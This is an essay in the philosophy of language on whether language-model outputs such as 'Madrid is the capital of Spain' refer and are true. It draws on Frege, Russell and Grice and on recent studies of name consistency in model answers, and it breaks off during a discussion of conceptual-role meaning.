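# What language-model outputs refer to: reference, predication and truth in model-generated sentences

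## What is asked when we ask what a model's sentence refers to

A user asks a chatbot "What is the capital of Spain?", and its language model produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most people read this as they would read the same line in an atlas, taking "Madrid" to name a city and the rest of the sentence to describe that city correctly. Philosophers of language call the relation between an expression and what it stands for *reference*, and they have long disagreed about what creates it. They developed their theories with people in mind, who can visit a city, picture it, or at least intend to talk about it. A language model is a computer system that learns, mostly from text, to continue text. Its only contact with Madrid may be through what people have written, and whether it intends anything is disputed. We can therefore ask whether its sentence is about Madrid or only looks like a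 sentence about Madrid.

The example comes from Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), and the chatbot is Anthropic's Claude. They ask whether the answer is a sentence of English, whether it has its ordinary meaning and whether it expresses something true. They set aside the further question of whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The neutral word *output* refers to the string of characters the model produces, without settling what it means.

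### How a model produces the string

Before the model runs, software splits the user's question into *tokens*, items from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word or a fragment, so "Madrid" may be one token or two. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector starts out generic, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), so "capital" begins with the same numbers in a question about Spain as in a sentence about banking. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each vector, giving more weight to the tokens that matter in the context. In most chatbots a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so in the user's question the vector at "Spain" takes in information from "capital". The vectors at every stage of this process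 are called *activation vectors*.

From the last vector in the sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities. If z(j) is the score of token j, the usual formula is

p(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

which makes every probability positive and makes them sum to one. A program then picks a token, typically by *sampling*, a weighted random draw. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "Madrid" gets 0.95, "The" gets 0.04 and the rest of the vocabulary shares what remains. Then about 95 answers in 100 will begin with "Madrid". The program appends the chosen token to the text, the model repeats the calculation to find a successor, and so on until the draw yields a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

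P(t₁, …, tₙ | question) = Πᵢ P(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Another run of the same procedure might have produced the true sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid" or, very rarely, the false sentence "Barcelona is the capital of Spain".

The scores depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. During *pretraining*, an algorithm gradually changes the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of websites, books and other text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Spain?", it might well continue with "What is the capital of Portugal?", as a quiz sheet would.

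*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 is a useful case because the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents each stage. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the conversational version was fine-tuned on worked reasoning and then on examples of instructions with good responses. It then went through preference optimization, which shifts a model towards the better of two responses, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Chatbots in public use often have other components besides the model. Stone and Stojnić mention hidden instructions from the operator, documents that the system retrieves for the model to paraphrase, and step-by-step reasoning before the visible answer. A chatbot that has just fetched an encyclopedia entry on Spain has a different source for its "Madrid" from one that relies on its weights alone, even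 if the two answers are identical.

Although the city appears nowhere in the formulas, the output could still be about it. A physiologist could likewise describe a person's answer about Madrid in terms of neurons, muscles and air pressure without mentioning the city. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar mistake, which they call the *redescription fallacy*: concluding that a model only predicts tokens because pretraining minimizes errors in predicting them. Models also undergo post-training, and the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Fluency alone does not prove that the output is about the city.

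### Marks, strings and sentences

Hilary Putnam opened *Brains in a vat* (1981) with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He expected most people to say, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him. If someone walking past recognizes Churchill in the track, that person, not the ant, connects the track with him.

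Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the story to language. Ants at a picnic happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke is wrong, since Gödel proved this, but he has still made a statement about the mathematician Peano. The ants have made no statement about anyone, so marks can be readable as a sentence without referring to anything.

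The ants' track is an accident, whereas "Madrid" appears in the model's answer because people wrote "Madrid" in a great many texts about Spain, so it would be hasty to treat the two cases alike. Putnam's ant also has neither contact with Churchill nor any intention to depict him, and we can't tell from that case alone which lack matters more. A model might have one without the other.

The picnic also shows why a string differs from a sentence of English. The string "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a sequence of characters, and anything that leaves marks can produce it. The sentence belongs to a language, and its words have histories and meanings. Stone and Stojnić argue that having the right shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a word. A wave that leaves marks spelling "Spain" on a beach has not produced the word, but a typist who misspells "Madrid" as "Madird" has still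 written the city's name. Different words can also share a sound, as "capital" and "Capitol" do, or a spelling, as the "racket" used in sports and the "racket" that means noise do.

Some of the disagreement here is only about what "word" means. Mandelkern and Linzen use it for a string that may or may not have a meaning, so that everybody can agree that models output words. Stone and Stojnić use it for an item of a language, so they have to argue that models produce words at all.

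### What the words mean and what the speaker means

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes several senses of the verb "mean". If "Those spots mean measles" is true, the patient has measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is mistaken and there are empty seats. If a model's output means anything, it does so as the bell does, because "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" from a model would be meaningful even though it is false.

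Grice then distinguished the standing meaning of a sign from what a person means by it on a particular occasion. In his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in her audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the belief. He contrasts two ways of informing Mr. X that another man has been too familiar with Mrs. X, showing him a photograph and drawing him a picture. The photograph would raise Mr. X's suspicions even if he found it by accident, so the person who shows it to him does not mean anything by it in Grice's sense. The drawing's effect depends on whether Mr. X takes it as an attempt to tell him something or as a doodle, and the person who draws it does mean something.

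What a speaker's words mean can differ from what the speaker means, even when no one has made a mistake. Saul Kripke developed this point in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), with an example retold in the teaching notes *Kripke on Donnellan*. One burglar says to another, "The cops are around the corner." His words mean that the police are around the corner, but he means that the two of them should leave. Similarly, someone whose colleague has booked a flight to Barcelona to visit a Spanish ministry might say that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and mean that the colleague should change the ticket.

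They can also diverge through a slip. Stone and Stojnić imagine a quiz contestant who wants to say that cats are in the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. On their reading, the sentence is false whatever the contestant had in mind, and the contestant loses a point.

We can therefore ask both whether anyone means something *by* a model's output and whether the words themselves have a meaning. Perhaps nobody means anything by the output about Madrid, since the model may have no intentions and no engineer chose the words. That would leave the second question open. But the two questions may not be independent, since Grice suggested, as a first approximation, that the standing meaning of a sign comes down to what people intend to bring about by using it.

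The same distinction applies to reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish a person who refers to something from an inscription, a particular written occurrence of a word, that refers. A person may need beliefs and desires to refer, but producing an inscription that refers requires much less. When a photocopier copies a page of an atlas, "Madrid" on the copy still refers to the city, although the machine understands nothing. People can also refer to things they barely understand. A child who overhears the name and asks "Where is Madrid?" is asking about Madrid, even though she knows next to nothing about it. A model's score on a geography test therefore doesn't by itself show what "Madrid" refers to in its output.

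### Where the meaning comes from

The claim that "Madrid" refers to Madrid belongs to semantics. *Metasemantics* is the study of what makes an expression have the meaning it has, including why "Madrid" refers to that city and not to Toledo or to nothing. The answer might lie in speakers' intentions, the history of the name, or its links to other words. Grice's suggestion about standing meaning belongs to metasemantics.

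We can usually set aside the metasemantic question for a human speaker of English, because nobody doubts that the words have their normal meanings, but we may not be able to do so for a machine. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) consider a system that evaluates borrowers and outputs "Lucie is high risk". They point out that the output's English form alone does not make it mean that Lucie is high risk. Showing that it does mean this requires a metasemantic argument, and such arguments are controversial. They still think it obvious that ChatGPT can tell people that Paris is the capital of France, and that we can be much surer of this than of any theory of meaning.

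Millière and Buckner observe that a person's metasemantic theory also affects what they count as evidence. Someone who thinks history fixes reference will look at where the training text came from, while someone who thinks inner states fix it will examine the activation vectors.

A further question is whether an expression's meaning is original or derived from another source. John Searle, quoted by Cappelen and Dever, gave the example of the French sentence "j'ai grand soif". It means "I am very thirsty", but the same sequence could have meant something else or nothing, and it owes its meaning to the people who use French. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about copies. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word in the thousandth printed copy also refers to him, as does a photocopy of that page, even if the page fell into the machine by accident.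 They call the biographer's reference *basic* and that of the copies *derivative*. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference or meaning. Derivative reference is still reference, so the photocopy is about Shakespeare just as much as the manuscript is.

Text can also derive its meaning from people's purposes. A departure board that shows "Madrid 14:05" is usually said to be meaningful because engineers designed it to display destinations and times. Stone and Stojnić doubt that this explanation applies to chatbots, since no designer decided what information a chatbot's answer should express or that "Madrid" was the right word for it. If the output's meaning is derivative, it seems more likely to come from the model's training texts than from the builders' plans.

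### Name, predicate and sentence

We can ask three questions about the output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The first is whether "Madrid" stands for anything, and if so, whether it stands for the city. The second is whether the predicate "is the capital of Spain" stands for a property, and whether the output applies that property to the thing named. The third is whether the whole sentence is true or false. The logician Gottlob Frege, whose work is the source of much of the modern theory, held that names refer to objects, predicates to concepts, and sentences to truth values.

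An answer for one need not settle the others. Some nineteenth-century astronomers believed in a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, which they named "Vulcan". No such planet exists, so in "Vulcan is a planet" the name refers to nothing, although the predicate has its usual meaning. The borrower-scoring system could be the opposite case, where "Lucie" refers to a particular customer but "high risk" stands for some pattern in the data that English has no word for.

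Lederman and Mahowald describe a machine that picks single words at random from human writing and copies them out one after another. They argue that each copied word keeps its reference, as it would on a photocopy. The result is nearly always gibberish, but very rarely the machine will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that even this string is only a row of words and not a sentence, because nothing in the process bound the words together. A modern language model works quite differently, but the example shows that a string of words can fail to make a statement even when each word in it refers.

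The three questions partly overlap. The predicate "is the capital of Spain" contains the name "Spain", so any uncertainty about names also applies to the predicate. Truth depends on the world as well as on the words. If Spain moved its capital to Seville tomorrow, a model trained last year could still produce "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The sentence would be false, even though the reference of "Madrid" would not have changed.

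## What names, predicates and sentences each refer to

Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is a branch of logic, and for that he needed a notation in which every sign stood for something definite. His lecture *Function and Concept* (1891) starts from expressions such as 2·1³ + 1, 2·2³ + 2 and 2·4³ + 4, which stand for the numbers 3, 18 and 132. They share the pattern 2·( )³ + ( ), and Frege called what this pattern stands for a *function*. When a number, the *argument*, fills both gaps, the result is a number called the *value*.

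Frege then let things other than numbers fill the gap. "The capital of" also stands for a function, and in his example it gives Berlin for the German Empire. For Spain it gives the city of Madrid, not the word "Madrid".

### Objects and concepts

Equations can have gaps as well. "( )² = 1" gives a true equation if we fill the gap with −1 or 1, and a false one if we fill it with 0 or 2. Frege took this expression to stand for a function whose values are the two truth values, which he called the True and the False. He used *concept* to mean any function whose value is always a truth value, not an idea in someone's mind.

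The predicate in the sentence about Madrid works the same way. If C is the function that "( ) is the capital of Spain" stands for, then

C(Madrid) = the True

C(Lyon) = the False

and the whole sentence refers to whatever value comes out. Anything that is not a function Frege called an *object*, so cities, people, numbers and the truth values themselves are all objects. He also required a concept to give a value for every object whatever, which means that C has to give the False for the Sun and for the number 7. Plenty of everyday predicates fall short of this standard. For a town of 50,000 people, there may be no right answer to whether it "is large".

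Frege's concepts are also coarser than what we would normally call properties. Rodrigues (2024), in *Frege on the reference of sentences*, notes that Frege treated concepts extensionally, distinguishing them only by which objects fall under them. "Is the capital of Spain" and "is the most populous city in Spain" are both true of Madrid and of nothing else, so in Frege's scheme their referents do not differ, even though the two predicates seem to describe the city in quite different ways.

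Frege's *On Concept and Object* (1892) distinguishes two uses of "is". In "the morning star is a planet", it attaches a predicate to a name. In "the morning star is Venus", it means "is no other than", so we can swap the two names. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" uses "is" in the second way, because Frege counted "the capital of Spain" as a name. So when a model prints "the capital of Spain", it prints a name of Madrid, assuming that its words have their normal meanings. The longer phrase "is the capital of Spain" is a predicate, with a gap before it for a name. It refers to a concept that only Madrid falls under, not to Madrid itself.

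### The concept *horse*

Frege described functions as *unsaturated*, or incomplete, on the grounds that the parts of a thought have to hold together. If we write "Madrid" next to "the concept *capital of Spain*", we have a list of two names, and adding "the relation of an object to a concept it falls under" only makes it a list of three. "Madrid falls under the concept *capital of Spain*" is a sentence because "( ) falls under ( )" has gaps for the names to fill. At least one part of any sentence must have a gap, and Frege held that what such a part refers to is also incomplete.

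This led Frege into a famous puzzle. The philosopher Benno Kerry had objected that something could be both a concept and an object. His example was "the concept 'horse' is a concept easily attained", whose subject is a concept that the sentence treats as an object. Frege replied that a singular phrase beginning with "the" always stands for an object, so "the concept *horse*" does too. He accepted the consequence that the concept *horse* is not a concept, even though the city of Berlin is a city. He blamed the awkwardness of language and asked his readers for "a pinch of salt".

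The puzzle affects Frege's own theory too. Suppose we say that "is the capital of Spain" refers to the concept *capital of Spain*. The phrase "the concept *capital of Spain*" names an object, so by Frege's rule we have given the predicate the wrong kind of referent. We can avoid this by saying instead that the predicate yields the True for the capital of Spain and the False for any other object. That is enough to work out truth values, and I see no damage to the logic. But we can't ask which thing a predicate stands for in quite the way we ask which city "Madrid" stands for.

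### Why give a sentence a referent?

It is less natural to think that a whole sentence refers to something. Frege's *On Sense and Reference* (1892) argues that what a sentence says, which Frege called the *thought*, is the sentence's *sense*, the way it presents its referent, and not the referent itself, although it is the obvious candidate. If the referent of a sentence depends on the referents of its parts, then swapping one name for another name of the same object should not change it. Frege used "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to Venus. In our example, we can replace "Madrid" with "the city that houses the Prado". Someone who believes that the Prado is in Barcelona might accept the original sentence and reject the new one, so the two sentences express different thoughts, even though they have the same truth value.

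Frege also asked why we care whether names refer. A reader can enjoy the story of Odysseus coming ashore at Ithaca without caring whether "Odysseus" names anybody. Whether the name refers matters once the reader asks if the story is true. Frege took this as a sign that a sentence's truth value depends on what its names refer to.

Rodrigues points out a gap in the argument, which is that truth values pass the substitution test but something else might also pass it. He fills the gap with the premise that a sentence refers either to its thought or to its truth value, and he defends this premise using Frege's earlier notion of "conceptual content". Under that notion, two names of the same number have the same content, and so do "b is the successor of a" and "a is the predecessor of b". So "0 = the predecessor of 1" has the same content as "1 = the successor of 0", which has the same content as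 "1 = the predecessor of 2", which has the same content as "2 = the successor of 1", and so on. Eventually every true equation of arithmetic has the same content, and the equations have their truth in common. This is a reasonable defence of Frege's choice of truth values for a language of arithmetic, though Rodrigues grants that the choice is implausible as a theory of meaning.

Frege also had a technical motive for holding that sentences refer to truth values. Bentzen (2020) explains in *Sense, reference, and computation* that Frege's notation expressed "if and only if" with an equals sign. To prove a central theorem about numbers, Frege needed to treat two sentences that imply each other as equal, which he could do if both referred to truth values. Outside logic, the idea has been criticized. Russell wrote to Frege in 1902 that he could not believe a sentence refers to the True as a name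 refers to a person. Michael Dummett, quoted by Ruffino in *Church's and Gödel's Slingshot Arguments*, called the idea "an almost unmitigated disaster" for Frege's philosophy of language.

Since there are only two truth values, all true sentences have the same referent. Frege accepted this and wrote (2² = 4) = (2 > 1) as a correct equation. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Seven is a prime number" both refer to the True, so we can't tell what a sentence is about from its referent.

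### The slingshot

Other logicians tried to show that we have to accept this result if sentences refer to anything. Alonzo Church published the first explicit argument in 1943, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument*, and Kurt Gödel sketched another a year later. Jon Barwise and John Perry named this family of arguments the *slingshot*, because they do so much with so little. A simple version takes four steps:

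1. Madrid is the capital of Spain.
2. Lyon is the thing x such that x is Lyon and Madrid is the capital of Spain.
3. Lyon is the thing x such that x is Lyon and seven is a prime number.
4. Seven is a prime number.

The second sentence is true exactly when the first is. If Madrid is the capital of Spain, then Lyon, and nothing else, fits the description. If Madrid is not the capital, nothing fits the description, and the second sentence is false. Sentences 1 and 2 are therefore logically equivalent, and so are 3 and 4. Sentences 2 and 3 differ only in how they describe Lyon.

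If logically equivalent sentences have the same referent, and swapping descriptions of the same object doesn't change a sentence's referent, then all four sentences share a referent. We could have used any two true sentences for 1 and 4, so under these assumptions all true sentences refer to the same thing. A similar argument shows that all false sentences share a referent. Donald Davidson used the argument against the view that true sentences correspond to facts. If they do, he argued, they all correspond to one fact, which he called The Great Fact.

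Critics have attacked both assumptions. John Searle denies that logically equivalent sentences must correspond to the same fact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's page on the slingshot and facts. Barry Taylor accepts that principle but does not count "is identical to" and "the" as logical words, so for him 1 and 2 are not logically equivalent. Jonathan Bennett and Herbert Hochberg object to swapping the descriptions. Barwise and Perry reject both assumptions.

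The objection to logical equivalence looks strong. Sentence 2 mentions Lyon and sentence 1 does not, so anyone who thinks that sentences stand for particular pieces of the world has little reason to think these two stand for the same piece. But accepting the objection makes facts very fine-grained, because some facts will be different even though neither could obtain without the other.

### Russell on "the" and on facts

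Bertrand Russell had already undermined the step from 2 to 3. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, denied that a phrase such as "the author of *Waverley*" works like a name. "Scott was the author of *Waverley*" means, on his analysis, that one and only one entity wrote *Waverley*, and Scott was identical with that one. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" likewise breaks up into three clauses:

- at least one thing is a capital of Spain;
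- at most one thing is a capital of Spain;
- whatever is a capital of Spain is identical with Madrid.

With K for "is a capital of Spain" and m for Madrid, a logician would write

∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ x = m)

No part of this corresponds to the phrase "the capital of Spain". Russell would call Madrid the *denotation* of the phrase, because Madrid is the one thing that is a capital of Spain, but he held that the phrase has no meaning by itself. The descriptions in 2 and 3 of the slingshot therefore aren't two names of Lyon. Written out in full, one sentence contains a condition about Spain and the other a condition about the number seven.

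Russell argued for the analysis with a puzzle about King George IV, who wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. If "the author of *Waverley*" contributed only Scott himself to the sentence, the king would have wished to know whether Scott was Scott. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot whether Madrid is the capital of Spain isn't asking whether Madrid is Madrid.

Frege and Russell also disagree about sentences in which a description fits nothing or more than one thing. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, compares their views using the classic example "The present King of France is bald". For Frege, the sentence has a sense but no truth value if nobody is King of France. For Russell, it is false because it includes the false claim that there is such a king. A model could easily produce a more ordinary example, "Cape Town is the capital of South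 Africa". South Africa has three capitals, so the "at most one" clause in Russell's analysis is false. Russell would therefore count the output as false, while on Frege's view it is neither true nor false.

Russell explained the truth of whole sentences by relating them to facts rather than truth values. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* (1918), he described a fact as the kind of thing that makes a proposition true or false. The fact that Madrid is the capital makes the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" true. The city alone does not, since it would still exist if the government sat in Toledo.

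Russell held that a sentence is not a name for a fact, and he credited his former pupil Wittgenstein with showing him this. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" correspond to the same fact, which makes the first true and the second false. A name can relate to a thing only by naming it, and otherwise it is just a noise. So on Russell's view, the Madrid sentence strictly has no referent. It is true to a fact, and if a model denied that Madrid is the capital, its sentence would be false to the same fact. Russell added that nothing in the symbols shows which of the two sentences is true, since otherwise we could learn about the world by inspecting sentences.

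### Sets of possible worlds

Another proposal, common in formal semantics, is that a sentence stands for a *proposition*, understood as a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. In some worlds Philip II never moved his court from Toledo to Madrid, and Toledo is the capital today. The Madrid sentence stands for the set of worlds in which Madrid is the capital of Spain:

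{w : Madrid is the capital of Spain in w}

A sentence stands for a set of possible worlds, and it is true if the actual world is in that set. "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is false because its set leaves out the actual world, but it still has as definite a referent as a true sentence does.

This view keeps the slingshot's assumption about logical equivalence, because logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, but it blocks the swap of descriptions. In a world where Toledo is the capital, nothing fits the description of Lyon in sentence 2, but Lyon still fits the one in sentence 3. The two sentences are therefore not true in all the same worlds, so they express different propositions. The view also distinguishes "is the capital of Spain" from "is the most populous city in Spain", since there are worlds where Barcelona has outgrown Madrid and Madrid is still the capital.

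The view that a sentence stands for the set of possible worlds in which it is true still has a version of Frege's problem. "Seven is a prime number" and every other truth of arithmetic are true in all possible worlds, so they all stand for the same set, although a pupil can know one of them without knowing the rest.

### From the parts to the sentence, and back

A model's output could be about Madrid on any of these views, but none of them by itself settles whether it is. They do constrain the answer, because on each of them what a sentence refers to depends on what its parts contribute. If "Madrid" in the output referred to nothing, as a name the model made up might, Frege's function C would have no argument and so no value, and the sentence would be neither true nor false. There would also be no city for Russell's fact to be about, and no way to sort the worlds into those where the sentence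 is true and those where it is false.

If "Spain" referred to nothing, the predicate containing it would have no referent, and the sentence would again have no truth value. Russell's analysis avoids this result for empty descriptions, which make a sentence false, but not for empty genuine names.

Schüle suggests asking how language models can refer to the truth, rather than how their words have reference of their own, though he allows that the words may be part of the explanation. On Frege's scheme they must be, because a sentence gets its truth value only through its parts. If a model's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true, then "Madrid" and "is the capital of Spain" must each refer to something.

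But we cannot tell what they refer to from the truth value. Suppose "Madrid" in the output referred to Paris, and "Spain" to France. The sentence would still be true, because Paris is the capital of France. A further output, such as "Madrid lies on the Manzanares", would rule out this reading only if "Manzanares" refers to the Manzanares and not to the Seine. Philosophers have built a general argument, the permutation argument, on reassignments of this kind.

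## Sense, mental images and word-to-word meaning

"The morning star is the evening star" states a discovery in astronomy, while "The morning star is the morning star" is obvious to anyone who understands it. Both names refer to Venus, so if a name contributed only its referent, the two sentences would be equally informative. Frege's *On Sense and Reference* opens with this puzzle. Frege objected to reading the informative sentence as a claim that two names stand for the same object. He argued that people are free to use any sign for anything, so on that reading the sentence would describe only how we have chosen to use two signs, and not what astronomers had found out about a planet.

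Frege answered that the two names for Venus have different senses. One presents Venus as a bright body in the morning sky and the other as a bright body in the evening sky, and astronomers needed observation to establish that both names refer to the same planet. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is informative for the same reason, since it also joins two names of one object.

### Images, grasping and intentions

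Frege explained the difference between a sense and an idea with the example of someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the referent, the image that the lens forms inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina to the idea. The image inside the telescope shows the Moon from only one side, but several people can look at it in turn, while the retinal image belongs to one observer.

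A zoologist and a horseman may picture different things when they hear "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse, and still be talking about the same horse. If meanings were ideas in each person's mind, the two could not disagree about it. Frege, in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918), compared such a dispute to two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. He also excluded tone from meaning. A speaker who says "nag" instead of "horse", or adds "alas", reveals her attitude but doesn't change the conditions under which her sentence is true.

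Frege held that grasping a sense requires a mind. A person who grasps the thought that Madrid is the capital of Spain goes through a mental process, and something in her consciousness has to aim at the thought. The thought is not part of her consciousness, and it can be true even if nobody ever grasps it. Frege never explained how a mental process reaches something outside every mind, and he called this process "perhaps the most mysterious of all" (quoted in Rousse 2015, *Demythologizing the Third Realm*).

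Frege has no theory of what speakers intend. Others give intentions the main role. For example, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker's intention settles whether "bat" refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

Frege held that a mental picture is not the meaning of a word, so he would reject the argument that a model's word "Madrid" is empty because the model has no picture of Madrid. He even suggested that a thinker might grasp thoughts without any sense impressions. He argued that seeing a tree requires something besides impressions, and that because this extra ingredient is not sensory, it might also work without them. Rousse identifies this ingredient with the ability to use and understand language, and especially to tell an assertion, which other people can contradict, from a mere expression of feeling. If Rousse is right, whether a machine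 has that ability matters more than whether it can see.

Frege excluded mental images from meaning, but he still required something in a thinker's consciousness to be aimed at the thought. Excluding images does not show that a language model thinks or that its output has a sense. However, a photocopied sentence keeps its sense because it belongs to English, and a model's output might have a sense for the same reason, whatever goes on inside the model.

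### Are a model's vectors like senses?

Schüle collects eight properties of sense from Frege's writings and argues that a model's vectors share nearly all of them. The left column below paraphrases his list, and the right column gives the model feature closest to each property.

| Sense, according to Frege | Vectors in a language model |
|---|---|
| Anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp it | It depends on whether we count the model as knowing the language |
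| Every well-formed name has one | Every string gets vectors |
| A word can have a sense but no referent | "Odysseus" gets vectors, as "Madrid" does |
| A word with a referent can have several senses | "Madrid" gets different vectors in different texts |
| Many people share it | Anyone with access to the model can inspect the vectors, and similar training produces similar ones |
| The same word in the same context has the same sense | The same model computes the same vectors from the same text |
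| A sentence has a sense, but may lack a truth value | The model computes vectors for a sentence whether or not it is true |
| The senses of the parts contribute to the sense of the whole | The vectors of the words contribute to those of the sentence |

Schüle thinks only the first row is open to dispute, and he points out that Frege did not require much linguistic competence. He does not claim to have found exactly what Frege had in mind.

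Some of these matches are easy to achieve. A model computes vectors for "Spain of the is" just as it does for "the capital of Spain", so having vectors can't be what gives an expression a sense. Vectors also change when the sense presumably stays the same. The vector at "Madrid" differs between "We flew to Madrid" and "We drove to Madrid", though the name presents the city in the same way both times.

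The numbers themselves can't be the sense either. If we rotate the whole space of vectors, the numbers change, but all the lengths and angles stay the same, because for any rotation R and any vectors x and y

(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

With matching changes to its weights, the model would still produce the same text. Schüle accepts that a single point means nothing by itself. He proposes that the sense of a word is the word's position relative to all the other words and sentences in the model.

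The main difficulty is that a sense has to determine a referent, if there is one. Michael Dummett, whom Schüle quotes, described sense as a means of determining reference, and Gareth Evans held that there can be no sense without a referent. Schüle follows Frege, who allowed senses without referents, such as that of "the least rapidly convergent series". But even on Frege's view, two names with the same sense can't have different referents.

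Relative positions fail this test. Imagine two planets whose inhabitants write exactly the same texts, although "Madrid" names a different city on each. If engineers on both planets train a model from the same starting weights, on the same texts in the same order, they will get the same vectors. The name has different referents on the two planets, so by Frege's principle it has different senses, and the vectors can't be those senses.

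A defender of Schüle could reply that the same is true of people. Two people whose brains are in the same state could be talking about different cities, an argument of the kind Hilary Putnam made famous with a story about human twins. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that vectors are senses. It suggests instead that no inner state of a person or a machine is a sense, which was Frege's view. A vector is more like the thing in a thinker's consciousness that aims at the thought, which Frege warned against confusing with the thought itself.

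*A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) formally models the same gap. It treats the two names of Venus as two points in a space of states, which for a language model would be its vectors. Comparisons within that space keep the points distinct, but evidence from outside it, here the astronomers' calculation of positions, groups them together. The referent of a name is the class of states grouped in this way.

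### Do a model's words refer to other words?

Frege thought that words change their referents in reported speech. Replacing "Madrid" with another name of the city in "Ana believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain" could make the sentence false, because Ana may not know that both names stand for the same place. He concluded that "Madrid" refers here to its usual sense, its *indirect reference*, and not to the city. Schüle remarks that language models seem to treat words as if they always had indirect reference, since a model works with text, where words can refer directly only to other words.

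The comparison conflates two things that Frege distinguished. Words in quotation stand for words, as in "'Madrid' has six letters", whereas words in reported speech stand for senses. It is also unclear whether a model's words stand for other words. "Madrid" has strong links to "Spain" in a model, as it does in an encyclopedia, but it doesn't stand for the word "Spain" in either.

Taken literally, the remark would also mean that neither the output "Madrid is the capital of Spain" nor the output "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" has a truth value. Frege holds that if every word in a clause refers to its sense, the whole clause refers to a thought and not to a truth value. Losing truth values would be a poor result for Schüle, who wants to know how models can refer to the truth.

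We can test whether a model responds only to names, and not at all to what they stand for, by asking it about the same thing under different names. A model that responded only to names might give different answers.

### One person, two names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with 14,672 facts from the database Wikidata. Each fact connects a subject to an answer through one of 16 relations, such as occupation. They took other names for the subjects from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They then had 15,888 pairs of questions that differed only in the subject's name. Thirteen models answered the questions without looking anything up. A pair counted as consistent if both answers were right or both were wrong.

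In a pilot on another set of questions, Pythia-12B, a fairly small research model, answered 23.7% of the pairs inconsistently. It correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but gave "actor" as the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. It could also fail with the name Wikipedia prefers and succeed with another. It answered baseball when asked for José García Castro's sport, but correctly answered soccer for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

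In the main experiment, the models did best with small changes in spelling and punctuation. Pseudonyms, birth names and abbreviations were harder, especially initialisms such as "NYT". Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but even the strongest models in the study made some of these errors. Nishida and colleagues also counted how often names occur in the training text of some of the models. Accuracy tended to rise with the frequency of the name in the question. It also tended to rise with the combined frequency of all the subject's names, often beyond what the first frequency explained. This suggests that a model carries over some of what it learns under one name to the others.

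The errors don't show that a model's names fail to refer to people. Someone who has never heard that Jack Back is David Guetta would also get only one of the two questions right, and both names would still refer to Guetta when she used them. Frege's theory leads us to expect this of names with different senses. A wrong answer about "NYT" is harder to explain this way if the model can say what the letters stand for. The scoring is also rough, because two different wrong answers count as consistent. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3, are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to those systems.

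In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 rephrase the questions itself, to try to rule out that its answers differed because it failed to recognise the two wordings as equivalent. On medal winners in Olympic downhill skiing, its answers to the original and rephrased questions agreed in 61.5% of cases, compared with 88.9% when it got the same question twice.

Names also differ between languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently across languages if they fail to match the names of the things involved. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) used 60,000 facts in 12 languages and found that training can improve consistency, but the method that raised it most did not carry over to freely worded answers.

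### Meaning as conceptual role

Perhaps a word can have a meaning without a referent. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes mainly from *conceptual role*, a concept's place in a network of other concepts. They were responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use English words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus might use "coconut" correctly in every conversation and still be unable to find a coconut.

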